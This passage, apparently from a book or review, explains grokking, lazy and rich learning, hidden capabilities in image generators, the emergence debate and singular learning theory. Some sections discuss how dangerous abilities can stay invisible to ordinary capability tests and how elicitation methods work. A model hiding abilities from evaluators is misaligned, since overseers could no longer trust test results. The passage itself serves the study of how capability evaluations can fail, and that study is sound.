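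The two progress measures were available too late to serve as a warning, because Nanda and colleagues used the finished network to identify the five frequencies that mattered. Researchers typically derive progress measures this way, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The measures also apply only to this task and gave no way to predict when the jump would come.

### How much data fixes a representation

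The physicists' accounts start from more general quantities than the five frequencies. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) asked how much data a network needs to generalise at all. Their toy model gives each number i a vector Eᵢ, adds the vectors of the two inputs, and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer.

Suppose the model has learned that 6 + 8 = 14. If E₅ + E₉ happens to equal E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same total for 5 + 9 and also answers 14, without ever having seen that example. Geometrically, the four vectors form a parallelogram. Training creates such parallelograms. If both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are in the training set, their totals must lead to the same answer, which tends to pull the totals together. Liu and colleagues replaced the full training process with a simpler "effective" loss, the average of

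|Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²

over all pairs of training examples with the same sum, after fixing the overall scale of the vectors. Physicists call a simplified theory of this kind an effective theory. It ignores the decoder and follows only the representation.

For the numbers 0 to 9, the training set must supply eight independent equations to force the vectors into evenly spaced positions along a line. The two remaining degrees of freedom are where the line starts and how widely the numbers are spaced. The theory predicts that a random training set will usually supply enough equations once it covers about 40% of the table. In experiments, the number of steps networks took to form an orderly representation changed sharply near the same point. Above that point, more data speeds up the slowest part of the rearrangement, which agrees with the shorter delays that Power and colleagues had seen.

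The predicted times matched the measured ones only qualitatively. The toy model also has addition built in, since it sums the vectors before decoding them, and a comparison with ten numbers cannot show whether the change would be sharper in a larger system. The theory explains why generalisation needs a minimum amount of data, but explains less about why memorisation comes so much earlier. To study this delay, Liu and colleagues varied learning rates and weight decay. Depending on the settings, the model generalised quickly, grokked, only memorised, or failed even to memorise. Grokking occurred at settings between those for quick generalisation and those for pure memorisation, and better settings could remove the delay.

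### Lazy and rich learning

The best-tested explanation of the delay uses the difference between lazy and rich learning. Simon and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment that Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues first ran in 2019. A "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network with three hidden units. The student's output is

f(x) = (α/n) Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

Here n = 200 is the number of hidden units, wᵢ is a unit's incoming weights and aᵢ is its outgoing weight. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the output scale α multiplies the whole result. Setting α = 0.1 produces rich learning, in which the incoming weights grow considerably and cluster around the directions of the teacher's three units. Setting α = 30 produces lazy learning, in which the loss also falls but the weights hardly move.

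When α is large, a tiny change in the weights changes the output a great deal, so the student can fit its data before its units have turned anywhere. Throughout training it stays close to a linear approximation around its starting weights w₀:

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀)

A lazy network is thus nonlinear in its inputs but almost linear in its weights, the reverse of a deep linear network. It can only recombine the features that its random starting weights provide. Simon and colleagues compare the lazy and feature-learning regimes to the bending of a material. The atoms keep their arrangement under a small force, but a larger force changes the material's internal structure.

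Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a grokking network starts out lazy and becomes rich late. Their main example has D input numbers and a target that is the square of a single weighted sum of them. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn this target, while a rich one needs on the order of D, which is roughly 10,000 versus 100 when D = 100. With 1,000 examples, a network can fit the training data lazily but fail on the test set, then generalise once its weights align with the right combination of inputs.

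According to this account, grokking requires starting features that suit the task poorly, a dataset large enough for generalisation but too small for training and test loss to fall together, and a network that starts in the lazy regime. Kumar and colleagues tested the lazy-regime condition by changing α. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used, a smaller α eliminated the delay and a larger one lengthened it. Lowering α also removed grokking from a network trained on handwritten digits, where earlier researchers had induced it with large starting weights. Large starting weights make a network lazy, which would explain why those researchers had linked grokking to weight size.

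Grokking does not always require weight decay. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked even though its weights grew overall, so weight decay favouring a more efficient generalising solution can't explain every case. But Nanda and colleagues' transformer did not grok without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay may help push a network out of the lazy regime. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear.

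The lazy-to-rich account has better support than one that only matches the shape of a curve, because its evidence comes from interventions in several kinds of network. It does not yet provide a formula for how long the delay will last or exactly how much data a network needs.

### Is grokking a phase transition?

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) makes the most literal use of physics. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the order parameter jumps and the two phases can coexist, whereas in a continuous transition it grows from zero without a jump.

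One of their two systems is a student network that learns from a teacher whose output depends on a single direction in the input. The teacher's output has an easily learned linear part and a harder cubic part. The order parameter is the overlap between a hidden unit's weights and the teacher's direction. At first the overlaps of all units fluctuate around zero. A mixed phase follows, in which some units have an overlap near 1 or −1 while the others stay near zero, much as droplets form in a vapour. Finally, all the units align with the teacher.

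To test this, Rubin and colleagues added random noise to every training step and ran 200 networks until they reached equilibrium. The student began to learn the cubic part when the noise fell below a critical strength of about 0.18. As they scaled up the network, the input and the dataset together, the change became sharper and matched the theory more closely, so it counts as a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

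Grokking happens during training, but Rubin and colleagues' theory describes networks at equilibrium. It compares fully trained networks as the noise, the amount of data or the width of the network varies, whereas Power and colleagues saw a jump within one training run under fixed conditions. Rubin and colleagues point out that networks often behave similarly as functions of training time and of dataset size, which makes a connection plausible, but they do not derive one. Their main approximation also removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking, although they report the same changes in the features with finite datasets, where the gap exists. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes longer training as one trigger of the jump in this theory, which goes beyond what Rubin and colleagues calculated.

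*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure, in which researchers vary the size of the system, measure a property of its representation, and rule out a smooth change before asking whether the transition is first-order or continuous. Delayed generalisation and sharp reorganisation are not enough to show that a phase transition has occurred. One rival account treats grokking as the relaxation of a glass, whose molecules can keep rearranging very slowly without a phase transition. A long delay in training might have a similar cause.

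### Rounding errors and other causes

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace much of the delay to how computers calculate the loss. A transformer gives each possible answer a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. If two answers have scores of 2 and 0 and the first is right, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both scores lowers the loss to 0.018 without changing the network's choice.

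Prieto and colleagues found that once a network has memorised its training data, the gradient points largely in this unproductive direction, and the scores grow until rounding errors set in. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so if the right answer's score exceeds each of the 112 others by 30, their combined contribution of about 10⁻¹¹ is rounded away. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the example no longer pushes the right answer's score upwards. Without weight decay to restrain the scores, training can stall at this point before test accuracy has improved at all.

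Prieto and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. Calculating the softmax with 64-bit numbers postponed the stall. Replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly allowed networks that had previously only memorised to grok without weight decay. A training rule that removes the unproductive part of the gradient made them generalise without a long delay. They also represented each number by a random string of 14 binary digits instead of a separate symbol, which made the table harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together, so modular addition does not by itself cause grokking.

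These results help explain why some networks need weight decay and others do not. They can't account for the networks that Kumar and colleagues trained with squared error, because scaling up a correct output increases that loss. The lazy-to-rich account doesn't cover every case either. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression, which has no internal features to learn. They suggest that it may occur in any model whose search for a solution is guided by error and complexity. Several mechanisms probably produce the same learning curve, whenever a solution that fits only the training data is quicker to reach than one that generalises.

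### Larger models

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, so it is not confined to arithmetic. However, deliberately induced cases are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary training. Prieto and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that report it in more complex vision and language tasks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* extends the idea of abrupt transitions to small language models, but an abrupt change in training is not necessarily delayed generalisation.

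There is reason to expect less grokking in the main training of a large language model than in training on a small table, because the model sees much of its text only once or a few times and so has less opportunity to memorise everything first. Kumar and colleagues note that grokking is impossible with unlimited data. Fine-tuning on a small dataset comes closer to the conditions for grokking. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly lazy, which would meet one of those conditions but does not establish that these models grok.

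### What a flat test score leaves open

Developers use test scores to judge what a model can do and whether training is still changing it. After 9,000 passes, Nanda and colleagues' transformer had formed most of its circuit for addition, but its test curve was still flat and it would have failed a test on unseen sums. If a large model acquired a dangerous ability in the same way, a developer who saw no progress over several tests might wrongly conclude that more training was safe.

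Looking inside the model would help only if the developer knew what to look for. A progress measure from one finished model might work while training the next, provided the next one builds the same mechanism. The total size of the weights is easier to monitor but unreliable, since it fell before the jump in Nanda and colleagues' transformer and rose in networks trained by Kumar and colleagues and by Prieto and colleagues. Rubin and colleagues suggest watching for a few units whose weights or activity begin to stand out from the rest, as the first droplets do in their theory. Developers could do this without knowing the algorithm in advance, but Rubin and colleagues present it as a possibility and did not test it as a warning system for large models.

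## Image generators with abilities that ordinary prompts do not show

The grokking transformer had most of its circuit for addition before it could answer unseen sums. Tanaka's group found a similar stage in image generators, which already had a new ability but failed to show it when given ordinary prompts. The generators succeeded when the experimenters changed the models' internal activity or exaggerated the prompt. Such an ability is called a hidden capability.

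### Three kinds of circle and a missing fourth

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. These models learn to remove noise from pictures, and make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The training pictures were 32 by 32 pixels, and each showed one object at a random position. A program drew them, so the experimenters could set the object's shape, colour and size.

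In the main experiment, the model trained on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. Since the training set included both blue circles and small circles, a model that treats colour and size as separate properties should be able to combine blue and small. The prompts were lists of numbers for colour and size, which avoids the ambiguity of words. A separate network, which made no errors on a held-out set of pictures, classified the colour and size of whatever the model drew.

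Park and colleagues describe training in a "concept space", which has one axis for each property. They asked successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) for small blue circles. Each checkpoint's two coordinates were the share of the judging network's confidence that went to "blue" and the share that went to "small". A checkpoint at (0.1, 0.9) almost always draws small circles but seldom blue ones. The checkpoints form a path that should end at (1, 1).

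### Concept signal and sudden turns

How fast the model learns a property depends on how much that property changes the picture. Park and colleagues call this the concept signal:

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

Here z is the list of properties, zᵢ is one of them, and G is the program that turns the list into a picture. The experimenters could adjust the signal directly. For example, a red of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and a blue of (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), given as amounts of red, green and blue light, are four times as far apart as (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The experimenters measured learning speed as 1 divided by the number of training steps the model needed to reach 80% accuracy on small blue circles. Larger differences in colour made the model learn colour faster, and larger differences in size made it learn size faster. The deep linear network similarly learns modes with large singular values first, but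 here the evidence is a measured trend, and there is no formula for the learning time.

When one signal is much stronger than the other, the path is indirect. A model with a strong size signal, when asked for a small blue circle, first draws small red circles, a type it knows from training. Park and colleagues call this concept memorisation. The path heads for the corner of concept space for small red circles, then turns sharply towards the corner for small blue ones. The usual loss and accuracy curves do not show when this happens.

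They reproduced these paths with a simple equation in which the model is drawn towards a target that moves from the wrong corner to the right one. They built this movement into the equation rather than deriving it, so the equation describes the turn without explaining it.

### Getting the circle before the prompt works

At the turn, the model still draws the wrong picture when an ordinary prompt asks for a small blue circle. Park and colleagues suspected that it could already control colour and size separately, so they tried two other ways of getting it to draw one.

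The first changes the model's internal activity. The model converts each prompt into a vector h, and the experimenters strengthened the part that stands for "blue" and weakened the part that stands for "large":

h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large

They tried four values each of α and β. This method is closely related to activation steering, which researchers also use on language models. The second method, overprompting, exaggerates the request. The ordinary blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), so they asked for bluer colours, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and kept the best result from five settings.

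| Method | Success in five training runs | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Some runs; the others never succeeded | About 8,000 |
| Internal intervention | All five | About 6,000 |
| Overprompting | All five | About 6,000 |

Both methods began to work at about the time of the turn. Neither worked before it, which matters because a strong enough intervention might in principle force a model to make a small blue circle even if it had not learned to. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that amplifies the effect of a prompt, also became useful only after the turn.

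A third test kept the ordinary prompt. Park and colleagues took the part of the finished model that converts prompts into vectors and put it into earlier checkpoints. In some runs, this let checkpoints draw small blue circles from about the point in training where the other methods started to work. The rest of the network in those runs therefore already had the ability, and further training mainly taught the model to convert the prompt correctly. In other runs the transplant did not help. This is to be expected where even the finished model fails on ordinary prompts, because it then converts them no better than the earlier checkpoints do.

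The experiment is small, and Park and colleagues did no significance tests. The comparison is also uneven, since the ordinary prompt had one attempt while the internal intervention had sixteen combinations of α and β. Picking the best of several attempts can inflate a score, but it would not explain why every combination failed up to a certain point in training and some then succeeded in all five runs. A more serious concern is that deep blue may be an easier request than pale blue. The transplant is the best evidence against this, but it worked only some of the time.

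### Vague captions and photographs

Captions often omit obvious details, such as the color of a red strawberry, so an image generator may treat redness as part of what a strawberry is. Park and colleagues imitated this in the blue triangle example from Tanaka's lecture by deleting the word "red" from some of the training prompts for red triangles. As the deleted share rose from 0% to 100%, the triangles the model produced for "blue triangle" changed from blue to purple to red. With half of the labels deleted, overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

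They also used CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. One model was trained on pictures of men with and without hats, but only on pictures of women without hats. Ordinary prompts for women with hats did not work within 2 million training steps, although internal interventions began to produce such pictures after about 500,000. In a second test, which left smiling women out of the training pictures, the path showed the same kind of turn, but the model never fully learned the combination. They report only a brief demonstration that overprompting can help Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, combine concepts.

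Park and colleagues hypothesise that a model gains the ability in a phase transition, but that it can be indefinitely longer before ordinary prompts begin to work. The ability did appear at much the same time across runs, but they did not test whether the change gets sharper in larger systems, which a physicist would want to know.

### Why combined abilities arrive late and fast

An earlier experiment by the same group shows why the ability to produce a combination can seem to appear suddenly. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) varied shape, colour and size. The model trained on pictures of a large red circle and pictures that differed from it in one property, so a small blue triangle was two changes away from any training picture. The model learned combinations one change away from the training pictures after about 20 passes through the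 data, and the small blue triangle only after about 40.

For a picture to count as correct, all three properties have to be right, so Okawa and colleagues multiplied the three scores. Suppose that the model is equally good at all three:

| Each skill | Average of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% |

The last 15 points of improvement in each skill add almost 35 points to the combined score. In the actual experiment, the model learned shape and size early and colour late, and its poor control of colour kept the combined score low until near the end.

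Okawa and colleagues extend this to any number of skills. If a model has probability p of acquiring each skill at each step, and never loses one, the probability that it has all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, this probability reaches one half after about 69 steps for one skill, 157 for three and 269 for ten. It rises from 10% to 90% between steps 11 and 229 for one skill, and between steps 157 and 454 for ten. With more skills, the rise therefore starts later and takes more steps, though it is shorter relative to the wait before it. The formula assumes the skills are independent, which real ones may not be.

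The number of examples also mattered. The model learned to change colour once the training set contained about ten large blue circles, and it needed more than a critical number of large red triangles to learn to change shape. Okawa and colleagues suggest that developers who want to keep a harmful ability out of a model may only have to remove enough relevant pictures to get below such a threshold. But they measured the threshold with ordinary prompts. Given the later work by Park and colleagues, a model below the threshold might still have the ability in hidden form, so it would be worth repeating the measurement with interventions before relying on it. Okawa and colleagues also compare their small models to laboratory mice and warn against applying the results directly to large generators.

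### A threshold from percolation theory

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tried to predict when a sudden ability appears. They used an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. The classes restrict which words go together, so a sentence can describe a man walking but not a telephone walking. They trained a transformer on a stream of new sentences with hardly any repeats, which rules out explanations of grokking that start from a memorised training set.

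The transformer learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and later it learned which descriptions suit which entities. Shortly after these changes, it got better at narrower tasks, such as unscrambling a sentence. Lubana and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent only if several tasks improve at once and the model has just learned a structure in the data that those tasks need. The order parameter that Bialek asked for is then how well the model has learned that structure.

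Their theory comes from percolation, the study of how separate clusters join up as one adds links. Suppose the training text mentions a walking man, a stoic man and a walking lawyer. The lawyer is linked to walking, walking to the man, and the man to stoicism, so the model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic. A telephone that only ever rings has no link to any of them. When the text has covered few pairs, the clusters are small and most such inferences are impossible. A large connected cluster forms once the fraction of all possible pairs that the model has seen exceeds

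p_c ≈ 1/√(|E| × |K|)

where |E| is the number of entities and |K| the number of properties. With 100 entities and 400 properties there are 40,000 pairs, and the threshold is 1/200, or 200 pairs. With 1,600 properties it would be 400 pairs. Four times as many properties should thus double the training time before the model generalises.

Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found this square-root rule for the accuracy of descriptions and for a continuous measure, the probability that the model gives to valid descriptions. The rule failed for unscrambling, where the onset grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, and with 1,800 entities the exponent was close to 2. They have no explanation for this. For now the theory predicts how the learning of one structure scales in one artificial language, but not when a model can use that structure in another task.

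### Are sudden abilities an artefact of the metric?

Interest in sudden abilities comes largely from language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This raised a safety concern, because a dangerous ability might also appear unpredictably.

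In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, then

accuracy ≈ pᴸ

For a five-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy p from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the accuracy of the whole answer from 3% to 33% to 77%. Small test sets exaggerate the effect because at p = 25%, whole-answer accuracy is about 0.1%, and a model will most likely get none of 100 questions right.

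Schaeffer and colleagues used the GPT-3 family of models to test whether the sudden appearance of abilities depends on the metric. Under exact scoring, multiplication and addition seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When they counted wrong digits in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth, and with more test questions even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the right option in a multiple-choice question gets the highest probability. The researchers also created "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

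This is the same arithmetic as in Okawa and colleagues' experiment, but the conclusion about which score misleads is the opposite. Okawa and colleagues consider the average misleading because it suggests steady progress towards a picture that the model cannot yet draw. I think both conclusions are right for different uses. The product matters to somebody who needs the whole answer, while the scores for the parts are more useful to somebody who wants to forecast it.

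Arithmetic cannot settle whether anything inside a model changes abruptly, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have some emergent abilities. Lubana and colleagues object that a smooth metric can be a bad one. For example, counting wrong digits scores 22 and 11 equally as answers to 10 + 11, although 22 is much closer to 21. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss in the main phase of training instead of their size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed equally well, and on certain tasks performance began to improve only below a particular loss, even under continuous metrics. The turns in concept space also can't be explained simply by the multiplication of scores, because each property is measured on its own axis.

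### Tests in language models, 2025–2026

More recent work has moved from the choice of metric to differences between training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on addition, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly. Anyone who trains a single model per size will therefore see a jump if a smaller model lands in the bad group and a larger one lands in the good group. With other seeds, they may see a smooth curve. Park and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since ordinary prompts worked in some of their runs and never in others.

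*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked for the same thing in Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints. The study covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs each. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at random times, when the model learned the attention patterns the task requires.

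An internal measurement can sometimes warn of such a change. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked how Pythia models learn to continue a repeated random sequence, which requires an attention component that looks back at the previous token. After about 1.07 billion tokens of training, that component's score was already about ten times its baseline, but the models could hardly copy at all. Copying had jumped by the next public checkpoint, and it did not come before the component in any model family. Having the component is weaker than having a hidden capability, because an intervention might not have made the models copy at that point. But it is more useful as a warning, provided researchers know in advance which component to measure.

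These models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and researchers still dispute whether abilities emerge suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps in performance but not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

### What a failed prompt is worth as evidence

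Evaluators usually test whether a model can do something dangerous by asking it to. This test can confirm a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out. Park and colleagues cite BIG-Bench, where language models did poorly on several tasks until other researchers prompted them to reason step by step.

Failure to bring out an ability is stronger evidence that a model lacks it when the method usually works on models that have it. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability. If ordinary prompts bring out the ability in 40% of the models that have it, a failure lowers that probability only to about 38%. If a stronger method succeeds 95% of the time, a failure lowers it to about 5%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for large models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists predicting which abilities better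 prompts or fine-tuning could bring out as an unsolved problem, and notes that fine-tuning can hide abilities in ways that are easy to reverse.

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes a stronger method. A soft prompt is a set of numerical vectors that gradient descent adjusts until the model produces the desired behaviour, while the model's weights stay fixed. The paper argues that such a search can always reveal the workings of a model trained by gradient descent. That seems too strong, because the search can get stuck before it finds a prompt that works. It can also overstate the model's abilities, since a long enough soft prompt may supply part of the skill it is meant to reveal.

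Park and colleagues' experiment suggests a check for this second error. Their interventions failed on early checkpoints and worked on later ones, so they alone did not supply the ability. Evaluators of a large model could likewise test their own method on an early checkpoint, or on a similar model they have good reason to think lacks the ability. Usually only the developer has the early checkpoints, and outside evaluators often cannot access a model's internal activity either.

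## The geometry of the loss landscape during training

Nanda and colleagues could follow the growth of the addition circuit only because they already knew its five frequencies. A developer who doesn't know which mechanism to expect needs a measurement that works on any network. One candidate is the learning coefficient, which measures how freely a network's weights can vary without noticeably increasing its loss. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009).

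### Many weights, one function

The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights. Each setting of the weights is a location, and the loss there is its height. Different locations often give the same function. In a network whose units turn negative sums into zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones does not change the output. Neither does swapping two hidden units along with all their connections.

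Huang and Deng use such symmetries to explain why the solutions of large networks form connected valleys. Separate training runs reach different solutions, but a curved path of near-zero loss usually connects them. In sufficiently large networks of some kinds, all the best solutions provably lie in a single connected region.

Much of classical statistics assumes that every setting of a model's parameters gives different predictions, so the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single best setting at the bottom. Neural networks violate this assumption, and statisticians call such models singular.

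Huang and Deng warn that simple measures of a valley's flatness, such as its curvature, are unreliable, because rescaling the weights can change the curvature arbitrarily without changing the function the network computes. Watanabe's theory describes a valley by its volume instead.

### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near a solution whose loss is at most ε above the solution's own. As Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, set out, this volume shrinks in a characteristic way as ε approaches zero:

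V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that affects the volume less than λ does. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly and the landscape is more degenerate at that point.

Two losses with two weights each show the difference. For w₁² + w₂², the good weights form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂², the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the good weights form a cross along the two axes. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, this cross has area 4√ε (1 + ½ ln 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

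| Allowed excess loss ε | Share of the square for w₁² + w₂² | Share of the square for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |

When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per weight, λ is the sum of the weights' contributions. A weight contributes 1/2 if the loss rises with its square, 1/4 if the loss rises with its fourth power, and 0 if it doesn't affect the loss. Steepness makes no difference, so w₁² + w₂² and 100w₁² + w₂² both have λ = 1. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so 2λ can be read as an effective number of weights.

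The cross can also represent redundancy between weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a network that outputs a + b − ab, with both weights at 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0, so each weight is a backup for the other. The squared error around this solution has exactly the form w₁²w₂². This kind of redundancy lowers λ.

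### A trade-off between accuracy and simplicity

Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability, which after n examples is proportional to e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss (leaving aside any initial preference among settings). How much probability a whole region receives therefore depends on its volume as well as its loss. Weights whose loss exceeds the region's minimum by much more than 1/n contribute little, and the volume of the remaining ones shrinks like (1/n)^λ. The region's total probability is thus roughly proportional to e^(−nL) n^(−λ), with L now its minimum loss. The negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

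F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. In physics, a phase's free energy likewise reflects a trade-off between its energy and the number of microscopic arrangements it allows.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.40 and λ = 100. B is more accurate but more complex.

| Examples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
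|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 1,091 |
| 8,100 | 4,140 | 4,140 |
| 20,000 | 10,099 | 8,990 |

The two are equal when 0.10n = 90 ln n, which gives n ≈ 8,100. The change is abrupt, since A is about 7,000 times as probable as B at 8,000 examples, while B is about 7,600 times as probable as A at 8,200. This resembles a first-order phase transition with n as the control parameter, because both solutions exist throughout and only their relative probability changes. The formula omits terms that grow more slowly than ln n, which can move the crossing point.

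### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can calculate such a volume directly for a network with millions of weights. In 2023, Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed estimating λ by random sampling. The sampler starts at the trained weights w* and takes gradient steps with added noise, while a spring-like force pulls it back towards w*. Ideally it visits each setting w with a probability proportional to

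exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

where β acts as an inverse temperature and γ is the strength of the pull. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The equipartition theorem from statistical physics explains why this works. In thermal equilibrium, every direction in which the loss rises quadratically has the same average energy, however steep it is. Here that energy is 1/(2nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 per direction. Directions in which the loss rises with the fourth power contribute 1/4, and flat directions contribute 0, consistent with the definition of λ.

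### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure within each stage. Studying how a network's structure forms, rather than only the finished network, is called developmental interpretability.

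The first transformer was a language model with two attention layers, no feedforward layers and about 3 million weights. The second had about 50,000 weights and learned to perform linear regression on examples in its prompt. Each example paired an input x with an output y, which was a hidden linear function of x plus some noise. The function changed with every prompt, so the model had to infer it from the examples.

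| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to look at the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learned to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what had followed it |
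| Language | After 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | It learned the best guess that ignores the examples, which is zero |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | It improved on typical prompts but got worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

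Attention heads are the separate units that carry out attention. The heads in the third and fourth language stages together form the induction circuit, which continues patterns that have already appeared in the text. These heads began to work together during the second stage, before the circuit was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

λ did not simply rise as the models learned more. It fell in the language model's third stage and in both of the regression model's long middle stages. In the regression model, many weights in the final normalisation step went to zero during this period, so the output no longer depended on many other weights. The theory of deep linear networks does not account for such falls, since those networks only ever add modes. The free energy formula at least permits them, because a lower λ at the same loss also lowers F, but Hoogland and colleagues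 say that a full explanation is still missing.

Other training runs produced similar stages. In the regression model, standard measures of curvature did not show the boundaries clearly. The match between stages and abilities is weaker evidence, because the researchers looked for changes after drawing the boundaries. Networks change in so many ways during training that some changes would probably fit any division. A comparison with randomly placed boundaries would help. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave to future work whether changes in the landscape cause changes in the model. The title of the 2025 journal version no longer includes the word "drives."

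### Susceptibilities

A single λ for a whole network can reveal that something changed, but not where. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Timaeus, borrowed a finer tool from the physics of magnets. A magnet's susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetisation changes when one applies a weak magnetic field. For a network, the "field" is a small change in the data. A fraction h of the training text is replaced with text of another kind, such as legal opinions, and the susceptibility of a component is

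χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

The quantity φ is the rise in the overall loss when only that component's weights vary, and ⟨φ⟩ is its average over the sampled weights.

Measuring χ does not require any retraining. Baker and colleagues show that

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original text, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Physicists use the same relation for magnets, whose random fluctuations without a field reveal how they would respond to a weak one.

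The new text can be as short as a single token in its context. If we subtract a head's average, a negative susceptibility means that random changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less probable, which suggests that the head helps predict it. A positive value suggests that the head hinders the prediction.

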